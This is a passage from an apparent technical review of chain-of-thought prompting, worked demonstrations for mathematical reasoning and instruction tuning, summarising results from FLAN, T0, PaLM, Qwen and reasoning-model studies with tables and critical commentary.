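| GPT-3 series | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 series | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 series (text-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The largest PaLM narrowly beat the previous record of 55 percent, which Cobbe and colleagues had set by fine-tuning a GPT-3 model on thousands of GSM8K problems and using a second model to pick the best of its answers. PaLM was given only eight examples, though it was three times the size of the GPT-3 model.

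The smallest models did worse with worked solutions. Wei and colleagues read some of their outputs and found chains of thought that were fluent but made no sense, and many that never reached a final answer. They concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion weights, although PaLM had already tripled its score at 62 billion. The gain also depended on how many steps a problem took. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1 percent whether or not the demonstrations included worked solutions. On MultiArith, a set of easy problems with several steps, worked solutions raised its score from 42.2 to 94.7 percent.

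To find out why written steps helped, the researchers varied the demonstrations for LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion weights. Written steps had raised its GSM8K score from 6.5 to 14.3 percent. When the demonstrations gave only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4 percent. When they replaced the equation with a row of dots of the same length, so that the model produced extra tokens with no content, it scored 6.4. When the steps came after the answer, it scored 6.1. Of these formats, only steps written in words before the answer raised the score. Extra tokens did not help by themselves, and neither did a reminder of the relevant mathematics.

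One example shows why an equation alone was not enough. A ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25 percent more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which mixes up minutes and points, and gave its value as 6. The expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. When LaMDA wrote out the steps, it calculated 5 points for the second period and a total of 9.

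Only a small share of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. When Wei and colleagues had a program redo the calculations in the largest PaLM's chains of thought, the model's score rose from 56.9 to 58.6 percent.

### "Let's think step by step"

To test whether a model needed worked demonstrations, Kojima and colleagues gave it only a problem followed by the sentence "Let's think step by step".

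Their method runs the model twice. In the first run, the model continues from that sentence and writes out its reasoning. In the second, it receives the problem and its reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program then takes the first number the model writes. Few-shot prompts don't need the second run, because the demonstrations show the model how to end its answer.

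That one sentence raised text-davinci-002 from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. Two worked demonstrations gave 41.3 percent, eight gave 48.7, and eight with the sentence added gave 51.5. The gain from the sentence alone was about four-fifths of the gain from eight worked demonstrations. Instruction tuning does not explain this, because the sentence also raised the largest PaLM, a base model, from 12.5 to 43.0 percent, though PaLM reached 56.9 with eight worked demonstrations.

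In 2022, worked demonstrations therefore helped mostly by getting the model to write steps, which it could already do. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is task recognition. The other 8 to 14 points could reflect better steps or final answers that were easier for a program to find. Kojima and colleagues tried a second wording for the answer cue, and it changed the GSM8K scores by about two points at most, so their program probably missed few correct answers, though later programs missed more.

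### A fault in the scoring

By 2025, much smaller models could write good solutions without examples. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether worked demonstrations still helped these models. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion weights), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion), Ministral (8 billion), and two older models, Llama 2 and the first Qwen (7 billion each). Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box.

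Widely used evaluation programs, including the one that Cheng and colleagues worked with, score GSM8K by reading the last number in the output. If a model boxes the correct answer, 72, and then writes that 24 of the kites were sold in May, the program reads 24 and marks the answer wrong. The demonstrations end with "So the answer is" and a number, so a model that imitates them puts its answer last.

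With the original scoring program, demonstrations raised the scores. Cheng and colleagues then corrected the program to read the boxed answer, and the zero-shot scores rose above all the few-shot scores. This comparison is not quite fair, because they corrected only the zero-shot scores. In later comparisons, they used the corrected program for both, and demonstrations still did not help the stronger models.

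For those comparisons, they chose eight demonstrations from the training set in several ways, such as at random, by similarity to the test problem, or by the number of steps in the solution. Zero-shot prompting nearly always did as well or better. When varying the number of demonstrations helped, it added only about 0.2 points. On MATH, almost every way of choosing demonstrations lowered the scores of the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion weights. Solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, made better demonstrations than the usual ones but seldom beat zero-shot prompting.

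Even with the corrected scoring, demonstrations helped the weaker models, which were the smallest Llama 3 model and the two older models. The first Qwen benefited from demonstrations while the 1.5-billion version of Qwen2.5 did not, even though the first Qwen has more than four times as many weights. Size alone can't explain this, so the difference probably lies in training. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on so many worked solutions that they no longer need any in the prompt.

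They also masked parts of the demonstrations with "xxx", still using the original scoring. Scores fell when they masked the questions and fell further when they masked the solutions too, but dropped to the zero-shot level only when they also masked the phrase "So the answer is". With the questions and solutions masked, the prompt contained no worked mathematics, so its remaining benefit must have come from the answer format.

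A similar fault could explain some other large gains from demonstrations, such as the one Xiong and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500.

### Demonstrations for reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought without being asked. DeepSeek tested its reasoning model R1 without demonstrations because it suspected that they would lower the scores, and OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models. Demonstrations might lower scores because they are usually short solutions, much less thorough than what a reasoning model would write by itself.

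Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with much better demonstrations. For each test problem, they searched 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put these in the prompt with R1's full reasoning. They gave the prompts to three Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. The tests were AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

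Every model did worse with demonstrations on both tests, and three demonstrations hurt more than one. On AIME, scores fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one demonstration and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, they fell by 1 to 5 points with one and 4 to 8 with three. A 6-point drop on AIME is only about two problems, but a 35-point drop is more than ten, which is hard to attribute to chance.

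Wang and colleagues blame two kinds of error. In one kind, the model copies the steps of a similar problem as if it were the same problem. In one of their examples, the test problem was about eight-digit numbers that contain each of the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The demonstration used the same digits for a different purpose and split them into two groups with sums of about 18. The model's solution then required the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions to each add up to 18.

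This example is weaker than it looks. The model may have copied the number without a reason, but its conclusion is correct. The digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to be equal or to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must be even, and 22 is impossible with these digits, so both sums are 18.

In the other kind of error, the model fails to transfer a useful method. One demonstration listed all pairs of neighbours to rule out forbidden arrangements. The test problem involved seating people in a row of chairs so that nobody had a neighbour on both sides. Listing the neighbouring chairs would have helped, but the model's solution instead used the much stricter rule that no two people could sit next to each other.

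An experiment gives better support than these cases. Write z for the reasoning and, as before, x, y and D for the problem, the answer and the demonstrations. The probability of a particular solution is then

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

so the demonstrations can do harm while the model reasons, while it answers, or both. Wang and colleagues let the model reason with one demonstration in the prompt, then removed it before the model gave its answer. This replaces the second factor with p(y | x, z). Scores improved but did not get back to the level without demonstrations. Some of the harm therefore arises at the answer stage, and some is already in the reasoning.

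Their remedy, Insight-to-Solve, never shows the model the demonstration's solution while it works on the new problem. The model first compares the two problems, then notes which techniques from the old solution might carry over, and finally solves the new problem with only those notes. An extended version also has it revise its reasoning several times. These are the AIME 2025 scores, together with those of majority voting, in which the model solves each problem several times without demonstrations and the most common answer wins:

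| Model | Direct | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 3 | Extended version | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

Wang and colleagues compare each version with a vote over a similar number of runs on the test problem. Insight-to-Solve beats the vote over 3 runs by less than one AIME problem on average, and the extended version does slightly worse than the vote over 32 runs. So the method makes demonstrations harmless, but much of its gain may come from doing more computation.

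*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite effect for ordinary chain-of-thought prompts. In reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, these prompts improved mathematical scores in most cases, with or without demonstrations, and reduced needlessly long reasoning. Some of the benefit probably comes from the instruction to reason step by step, since the prompts without demonstrations also helped. The two results may not conflict, because ordinary demonstrations are much shorter than R1's reasoning, and those in this study were not chosen for their resemblance to R1's output.

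### Up to 128 demonstrations

Recent models accept much longer prompts than GPT-3 did, so they can be shown many more solved problems. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations, using the written solutions that come with GSM8K and MATH. They tested four ordinary instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 series and four reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and two from the Qwen3 series).

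In mathematics, the non-reasoning models became erratic and often got worse as the number of demonstrations grew, even Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The reasoning models improved, but less steadily than Chung and colleagues suggest. On the geometry problems in MATH, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2, 65.8 and 65.1 percent with 16, 32 and 64 demonstrations, then 73.1 percent with 128. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the strongest model for which they give such scores, went from 76.0 percent with 16 to 75.8 percent with 128. These scores start at 16 demonstrations, so they do not show whether 128 are better than none.

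With 128 demonstrations, Qwen3-14B scored 73.1 percent on geometry when it could reason at length before answering and 65.8 percent when it could not. This doesn't prove that long reasoning lets a model use demonstrations, because it would probably help with any prompt. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 16 to 128 shortened the reasoning by about a quarter.

Chung and colleagues ranked training problems as possible demonstrations by how closely their wording matched the test problem. The most similar examples worked best for sorting bank customers' questions into categories, but for geometry and number theory they did worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set. In one case, the test problem gave a right triangle with sides of 60 and 80 and a line from the right angle to the longest side. The search returned another right-triangle problem, but its solution relied on 60-degree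 angles, which were no use here. Wang and colleagues also chose their demonstrations by similarity, which may have added to the losses they measured.

The order of the demonstrations can also affect scores. Chung and colleagues tried five random orders for each set and report that scores varied more as the number of demonstrations grew. A repeat with new demonstrations gave less clear results. In number theory, the standard deviation for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.4 with 128, but for Qwen3-14B it went from 0.9 to 0.8.

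They then looked for a good order for the demonstrations. Their method represents each demonstration as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and looks for a path through all the points that has short steps and few sharp turns. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are three demonstrations in a row, the turn at e₂ is the angle between the step from e₁ to e₂ and the step from e₂ to e₃. The aim is for topics to change gradually, as in a textbook.

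In geometry, this order raised GPT-5.2's score from 75.4 to 80.8 percent with 64 demonstrations, but only from 75.8 to 76.0 percent with 128. The model's best score, 81.2 percent, came with 16 demonstrations in this order. In a separate test, a smooth path through 16 demonstrations gave 80.4 percent, and a deliberately jagged path through the same 16 gave 72.7 percent.

### Which demonstration, and when

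Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes In-context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to work out mathematically when a demonstration helps. They had noticed that a single demonstration could make models fail on problems they had solved without it. For Llama 3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, this happened on 2 to 35 percent of those problems, depending on the model and the test.

Their analysis, like that of von Oswald and colleagues, treats attention to a demonstration as a small training step. They then ask whether this step would reduce the error on the test problem. Liu and colleagues prove that it does, within their approximations, if

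r × G > d × (s + c)

G measures how strongly the error on the test problem would respond to a change in the weights, and is small when the model already handles the problem well. The quantity s measures the same response for the demonstration, and is small when the demonstration is easy for the model. The quantity d is the distance between the model's representations of the demonstration and the test problem. The number r lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the model, while c depends on the test problem.

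So a good demonstration is close to the test problem and easy for the model. The condition also suggests why strong models gain so little. If a model already handles a problem well, the left side is close to zero, and hardly any demonstration can meet the condition. A demonstration that meets the condition is guaranteed to help, but one that fails it is not necessarily harmful, although Liu and colleagues treat failure as a reason to leave it out.

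The LMS3 selection method picks the demonstration with the smallest product of d and s. If that demonstration's d is not among the smallest few percent, LMS3 uses no demonstration. On MATH, this raised Llama 3's score from 32.4 to 35.3 percent. GPT-4's internals were not accessible, so it was tested with the demonstrations LMS3 had chosen for Llama 3. GPT-4 scored 75.8 percent on MATH with no demonstration, 75.2 with these, and between 69.1 and 74.2 with those from nine other methods, so every method lowered its score, LMS3 the least.

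All these methods choose the demonstration before the model starts work. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Process In-Context Learning*, choose it when the model runs into difficulty while solving the problem. Their program looks for words such as "wait" and "maybe", which tend to appear where the model's probabilities are spread over many possible next tokens. It then pauses the solution and asks the model whether the work so far looks confused and, if so, about what. The program searches for a solved problem that fits both the test problem and the description of the confusion, then inserts it into the unfinished solution for the model to continue.

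In one case, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise the house's value by 150 percent. The model had been taking 150 percent of the total $130,000, which gave a profit of $65,000. The program inserted a problem about a home worth 25 percent more than its owner paid for it. The model then applied the increase to the purchase price and got the right answer, $70,000.

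Gao and colleagues tested this on two R1-distilled models. The Qwen-based model, which has 7 billion weights, averaged 77.7 percent over four tests with no demonstration. With one demonstration chosen in advance, it averaged between 72.0 and 77.6 percent, depending on the method. With LMS3, a method that had helped Llama 3, it averaged 75.9 percent. With a demonstration inserted during the solution, it averaged 83.0 percent.

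Much of this gain comes from two small contests. The model went from 50 to 60 percent on AIME 2024, a gain of three problems, and solved three more in a set of 40 from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. On GSM8K and MATH-500, which are much larger, it gained 1.6 and 2.2 points. The pause alone doesn't seem to help, because a random demonstration at the same moment left the scores close to those with no demonstration. Results were worse with three or four interruptions than with one or two.

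### Learned, ignored or imitated

There are three main explanations for why worked demonstrations help less than they did in 2022. Recent models may have already learned the steps, they may ignore the demonstrations, or imitating the demonstrations may make them worse at solving problems.

Demonstrations still help older models, the first Qwen and Llama 2, even when the scoring is correct, which supports the view that recent models have learned the steps. That view can explain why stronger models don't gain from demonstrations, but not why some of them do worse with them.

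Cheng and colleagues argue that strong models ignore their demonstrations. They replaced half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models hardly changed in most cases. This shows that the models were not relying on the content, but it is equally consistent with the models having already learned the steps and gaining nothing from reading them again. Cheng and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 pays little attention to demonstrations on average, but an average over many attention heads can hide a few that matter, like the six that Gemma-2 needed for off-by-one addition.

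Another of their results is evidence that the demonstrations do have an effect. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights made almost the same number of errors on GSM8K with and without eight demonstrations, but only about half of the errors were on the same problems. It failed on 91 problems in both cases, on 92 only without the demonstrations, and on 91 only with them. The demonstrations therefore changed the outcome on 183 of 1,319 problems, about one in seven. Random sampling did not cause this, because the models always chose the most probable token. But even a meaningless change to the prompt can alter a long solution, so the mathematics in the demonstrations may not have caused the changes.

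Chung and colleagues come closer to separating the explanations. They replaced the textbook solutions in the demonstrations with ones the model had written, and in one test kept only those with a wrong final answer. With 16 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 scored 23.6 percent in geometry when given correct textbook solutions and 35.6 percent when given its own incorrect ones. The gap suggests that the model used the demonstrations, but if it had learned mathematics from them, it should have done better with the correct solutions.

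Chung and colleagues think the result arises because a model finds its own solutions easier to understand, but imitation would explain it at least as well. Textbook solutions are often terse, and a model that copies their style may skip steps it needs. Cheng and colleagues saw something like this in Ministral, which seemed to pick up oversimplified reasoning from its demonstrations.

Style cannot explain all the results, because the R1-distilled models did worse after reading R1's reasoning, which is in the style DeepSeek had trained them on. These models more likely copied content from problems that looked similar. Consistent with this, they partly recovered when the demonstration was removed before the final answer.

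Chung and colleagues also tested whether reasoning models use the steps in a long prompt. They kept all the problems and answers but replaced every solution with the solution to the first problem. If the models learned methods from the demonstrations, this should have removed most of the benefit of adding more. In geometry, Qwen3-8B rose from 57.6 percent with 16 demonstrations to 67.0 with 128 correct ones, and to 65.8 with 128 mismatched ones, so most of its gain did not come from the methods in the solutions. Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 points with correct solutions and 3.6 with mismatched ones, so it may have used some of the methods. Its final scores differ by only about 12 problems out of 479, however, which is too small a gap to support as strong a conclusion as Chung and colleagues draw from it.

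All these experiments use familiar kinds of mathematics, but written steps can lower accuracy when the examples are the only source of a rule. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested models on tasks that required inferring a pattern from pairs of inputs and outputs. Models were less accurate with chain of thought than when they answered directly, and the gap grew with the number of demonstrations. One reason, according to the paper's experiments, is that the reasoning puts more text between the demonstrations and the answer. Learning an invented operation like a ◇ b from examples is a task of this kind, so a test that always asks for written steps could underestimate how well a model can learn the rule from its prompt.

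## How training on many instructed tasks carries over to new ones

Developers hope that instruction tuning will mean users don't have to find demonstrations for every new task. Early experiments suggested that this works for many language tasks, but they included very little mathematics. It is also still unclear how much the tuned models learn from the meaning of the instructions.

### From datasets to a tuned model

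Developers usually start from existing datasets, since writing hundreds of tasks from scratch would take too long. For each dataset they write several templates, which turn an entry into an instruction and an answer. With film reviews, for example, the instruction might be to decide whether a review is positive or negative. For their 2021 model FLAN, Wei and colleagues also wrote some templates that reverse the task, such as an instruction to write a positive review. In classification tasks they listed the permitted answers in the prompt, so that the model would not write "certainly" when the expected answer was "yes".

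The next step is to mix the datasets. Some are so large that they would crowd out the others, so FLAN's training used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and ignored any examples beyond 3,000 when setting how often to sample from it. Suppose three datasets have 30,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples. With the 3,000-example cap, they are sampled in a ratio of 3:3:1, and the largest supplies 43 percent of the training examples. Without that cap, the ratio would be 30:3:1, and the largest would supply 88 percent. All 30,000 of its examples stay in the pool under the cap, but each is sampled a tenth as often as an example from the middle dataset.

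Training then adjusts the weights to make the answers more probable. Write r for the instruction, x for the input and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the answer. The loss for one example is

L(θ) = − Σ log p(y_t | r, x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}; θ)

where the sum runs over the answer tokens, t = 1 to T. The model reads the instruction and the input, but their tokens add nothing to the loss. In the kite problem, if the model gives the token "72" a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it would add only 0.11. The tokens in "The answer is" count in the same way, so a model can lower its loss noticeably just by learning what answers usually look like.

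*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes a loss with adjustable weights, λ_p for prompt tokens and λ_r for answer tokens. The usual loss sets λ_p = 0 and λ_r = 1. It argues that a model that gets no training signal from prompts may struggle with unfamiliar ones, and that giving answers full weight may make the model overfit to common patterns in them.

Instruction tuning uses much less text than pretraining. FLAN was tuned for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each. That is about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in its pretraining data. It would be surprising if the model had learned many new skills from so little text.

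To find out whether the tuning carries over, developers test the model on task types that they left out of the mixture.

### Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0

In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) reused the detailed instructions that the creators of nine existing datasets had written for crowd workers. These included definitions, warnings, and good and bad examples. Mishra and colleagues split the instructions into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or a wrong answer to a question, and called the collection Natural Instructions. They tuned BART, a model with only 140 million weights, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12.

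BART scored 32 with instructions and 13 without on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and takes word order into account. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because a model without instructions isn't told what a new task is. A more informative result is that BART did better on new tasks as the number of training tasks grew, but only if it had the instructions. It still scored far below models trained separately on each test task, which averaged 66.

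Mishra and colleagues also reported that BART beat GPT-3, which scored 24 despite being more than a thousand times larger. But when they removed the bad examples from the instructions, GPT-3 beat BART 44 to 35.

FLAN was a much larger experiment, with 137 billion weights and 62 datasets. For each test, Wei and colleagues excluded from training every dataset with the same type of task. When neither model was given demonstrations, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For each dataset, this result uses the template that did best on a small set of labelled examples, which slightly favours FLAN.

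The base model is a better comparison for FLAN, because the two differ only in the tuning. The base model was so poor at following instructions that, when given "The dog runs" and asked to translate it into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Wei and colleagues therefore tested it with GPT-3's prompts, which look more like ordinary web text. In French-to-English translation, it scored 7.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while FLAN averaged 35.5. With five demonstrations, the base model reached 34.7, so it could already translate, and the tuning mostly made demonstrations unnecessary.

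On other tasks, instruction tuning helped more than demonstrations did. On one difficult set of natural language inference problems, where guessing gets 33 percent, the base model scored 39.6 percent with no demonstrations and 39.0 percent with five, while FLAN averaged 47.7 percent.

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment at the same time in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They trained a single version of their 11-billion-weight model, T0, and left four types of task out of its training: natural language inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger.

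T0's scores are medians over many differently worded prompts, while GPT-3's published scores each come from one prompt. In the T0 paper's test of GPT-3 on ten wordings of a yes-or-no inference task, most scores were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, well below the published 63.5 percent. The comparison between the two models therefore probably put T0 at a disadvantage.

### What mattered in the training

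Wei and colleagues held out three clusters for testing and trained on between one and seven of the others. The average score on the test clusters rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, which made almost no difference, and had not levelled off at seven. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one also raised the scores, by almost 10 percent on average.

They then removed the instructions from training, to check whether practice on many tasks would have been enough. In one version the model saw only inputs and answers. In another, the name of the task and dataset replaced the instruction. These are the average scores over four held-out clusters:

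| Prompts in training | Prompts in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 37.3 |

The model trained on inputs alone saw no instructions during tuning, so its low score partly reflects an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The model in the second row avoids this problem because it was trained and tested on prompts of the same form, but it still scored 8 points below FLAN.

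Tuning helped little when the task was to finish a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. Pretraining already consists of continuing text, so an instruction adds little and can even lower scores. When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions from one sentence-completion test, T0's median score rose from 33.7 to 57.9 percent.

FLAN and T0 gave conflicting results on model size and the number of prompts. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and found that those with 8 billion weights or fewer got worse at held-out tasks. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. But T0, which has 11 billion weights, improved on its base model, and so did a version with 3 billion. Wei and colleagues also found that ten templates per dataset were hardly better than one, whereas extra prompts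 clearly helped T0.

Webson and colleagues offer two explanations. Their base model, T5, had first learned to fill in missing words, which may be better preparation than only predicting the next word. Their prompts were also more varied. One has the model imagine that it runs the website Quora and must decide whether to merge two questions. They did not test either explanation, but T0 shows that 8 billion weights is not a general threshold.

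### The missing mathematics

Wei and colleagues report no results for any mathematical task type. The closest dataset they tested is DROP, whose reading-comprehension questions can require counting or subtracting numbers in a passage. FLAN averaged an F1 score of 21.9 on DROP, compared with 3.8 for its base model and 80.5 for a model trained on DROP itself. FLAN's training mixture did include one dataset of mathematics questions, in a miscellaneous cluster that they never used as a test. To test FLAN on mathematics as an unseen task, they would have had to remove that dataset first.

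T0 is no more informative about arithmetic. None of its four held-out task types involves calculation, and Webson and colleagues replaced prompts that required explicit counting. They also tested it on some logic puzzles from another collection, but these require deduction and are a poor substitute for arithmetic.

These experiments show that instruction tuning can carry over from some language tasks to others, but they do not show whether it carries over to mathematics. One reason for caution is that FLAN could not return the second word of a sentence when asked to, which requires only counting to two.

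### Mixing prompt formats

*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier collections, including FLAN, T0 and an enlarged version of Natural Instructions, into a set of 1,836 tasks. Most earlier work had trained models on a single kind of prompt, either with demonstrations or without. Longpre and colleagues mixed zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and prompts that ask for a chain of thought. They expected that, at least in small models, training on one format would worsen performance on another.

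They found the opposite in a T5 model with 3 billion weights. Including demonstrations in as few as 5 percent of the training prompts improved the model's performance on prompts without them. Leaving demonstrations out of 10 percent of the training prompts improved its scores on prompts that had them. The exact proportion made little difference, since the best results came when anywhere between 10 and 90 percent of the training prompts had demonstrations.

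They also removed one ingredient at a time from the full mixture. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks on which an earlier Google model had done worse than people. Neither was in the training mixture. Each cell gives the score without demonstrations, then with them:

| Training mixture | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Chain-of-thought tests |
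|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 35.8 / 34.1 |
| No few-shot prompts | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 | 38.9 / 28.6 |
| No chain-of-thought data | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 | 28.8 / 24.6 |
| No reversed tasks | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 | 32.2 / 23.5 |

Zero-shot scores on BIG-Bench Hard and on the chain-of-thought tests were slightly higher when training left out few-shot prompts. These are the table's two exceptions to Longpre and colleagues' claim that mixing formats helps in every setting. Removing the reversed tasks, in which the model might write a question to fit an answer, lowered the zero-shot MMLU score most. Reversing a task takes almost no work, because the dataset already exists.

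As Longpre and colleagues trained on more tasks, from 8 up to the full collection, MMLU scores kept rising in all but the smallest model, and each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same amount. Scores on tasks in the training mixture peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly. A developer who cares about a few known tasks would therefore choose a smaller mixture than a developer who wants a model to handle new tasks.

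### Variety or volume

Adding tasks to a mixture usually adds data as well. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025) separated the two in *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, using a task simple enough to control completely. Each prompt contains a rule, such as aa → bac, and a string, such as caaba. The model has to replace the first match, which here gives cbacba. They trained each transformer from scratch on a million examples, varied the number of rules those examples covered from a handful to a million, and tested the models on new rules.

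Models trained on fewer than 300 rules always failed on new rules, even with more than 3,000 examples of each training rule. Those trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded, even with very few examples of each. A model can memorise what to do for each rule when there are few, but learning how to read a rule works better when there are thousands.

Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were all alike. Some models trained only on rules with highly regular patterns, such as a short string repeated many times. Those trained on 500 rules or fewer never succeeded on less regular patterns, and even with thousands of rules, models did worse when their training patterns were more regular.

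These thresholds are specific to the toy task. FLAN generalised after training on only a few dozen datasets, presumably because its base model had been trained on web text that contained many instructions.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result in algebra with Mistral-7B, a pretrained model. The prompt states a rule such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) and gives a long expression containing a part that fits it, such as (2x + 5)² − (3y − 6)². The model has to find this part, work out that a is 2x + 5 and b is 3y − 6, and apply the rule. With 50,000 training examples in total, accuracy on new rules was 44 percent after training on 10 rules and 80 percent after training on 40. On more deeply nested expressions, accuracy rose from 33 to 58 percent.

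This is evidence that training on varied mathematical instructions can help a model apply new rules stated in the prompt. The model does not have to discover the rule or decide which one a problem calls for. Some of the new rules may also have been familiar from pretraining, since textbooks contain many algebraic identities.

Variety helped less in practical programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues tuned a coding model on 18,000 coding examples and 2,000 general instructions, and it averaged 67.1 percent on standard tests. With 75,000 coding examples and no general instructions, it averaged 66.4 percent. The scores are too close to show which training set was better, but the first was about a quarter of the size. Replacing 5,000 of 20,000 coding examples with general instructions gave only 64.5 percent, about the same as using all 20,000 coding examples, so too much variety can erase the gain.

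### What happens to in-context learning

Whether demonstrations help an instruction-tuned model depends on its training. In the table above, the model that Longpre and colleagues trained without few-shot prompts scored lower on MMLU with demonstrations (38.7 percent) than without them (47.3 percent), probably because its training prompts had none. When Wei and colleagues included demonstrations in FLAN's training, FLAN did better with them on every cluster, and its scores depended less on the wording of the instruction.

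Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, asked what else the tuning changes. They tuned a version of T5 on 619 tasks and tested it on 93 tasks from categories they had left out. They measured in-context learning with three demonstrations in the prompt. They also measured how easily the model could learn each new task by fine-tuning, using up to 40 examples and a small set of added weights.

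Instruction tuning greatly improved in-context learning but made the model worse at learning new tasks through further fine-tuning. T5 without instruction tuning learned faster from the same few examples and ended with higher scores. Mueller and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning that while the model learned the training tasks, it lost some of the general knowledge from pretraining that would have helped with other tasks.

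They suspect that the forgetting also limits in-context learning. Tasks that the tuned model learned easily by fine-tuning were nearly always ones it could do from demonstrations, with a rank correlation of 0.94. That alone proves little, because an easy task is easy by either route. But the two abilities also changed together when the training changed:

- A model trained on at most 10 examples per task, about 6,200 in all, did better by both measures than one trained on up to 5,000 per task, about 1.5 million in all.
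- Adding one step of ordinary pretraining text for every three steps of instruction tuning reduced the forgetting and also improved in-context learning, although this text contained no instructions and came from a collection the model had already trained on.

In the first 50,000 training steps, in-context learning improved while the ability to learn by fine-tuning dropped. After that, both improved until training ended, so stopping early would not have helped.

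In other experiments, instruction tuning made a model easier to train further. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their instruction-tuned T5 and the original T5 on single tasks, including some that weren't used in the instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned model learned faster and reached higher scores. They used ordinary fine-tuning datasets, so the amount of data could explain why their result differs from Mueller and colleagues'.

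It cannot explain a result for FLAN. Wei and colleagues kept FLAN's weights fixed and trained only a short string of numbers placed before the prompt, using 32 examples from a held-out task. With this method, FLAN scored 83.0 percent on an inference test, compared with 52.4 percent for its base model, and it also beat the base model on all seven other tests. FLAN is well over a hundred times larger than the T5 model that Mueller and colleagues used, and larger models may forget less. But the training methods also differ, and nobody has run the comparison that would show whether size accounts for the difference in results.

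### Learning the task or learning the answer format

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) argue that much of the gain from instruction tuning could come from learning what an answer should look like. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from the enlarged version of Natural Instructions and tested it on 119.

First they stripped the meaning out of the task definitions, keeping only the list of permitted labels for classification tasks and deleting the definition for other tasks. Models trained and tested with these stripped definitions did almost as well as models with the full ones. Then they restored the definitions and replaced the training examples in the prompts with ones whose answers had the right form but were incorrect. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, and a small difference with 200.

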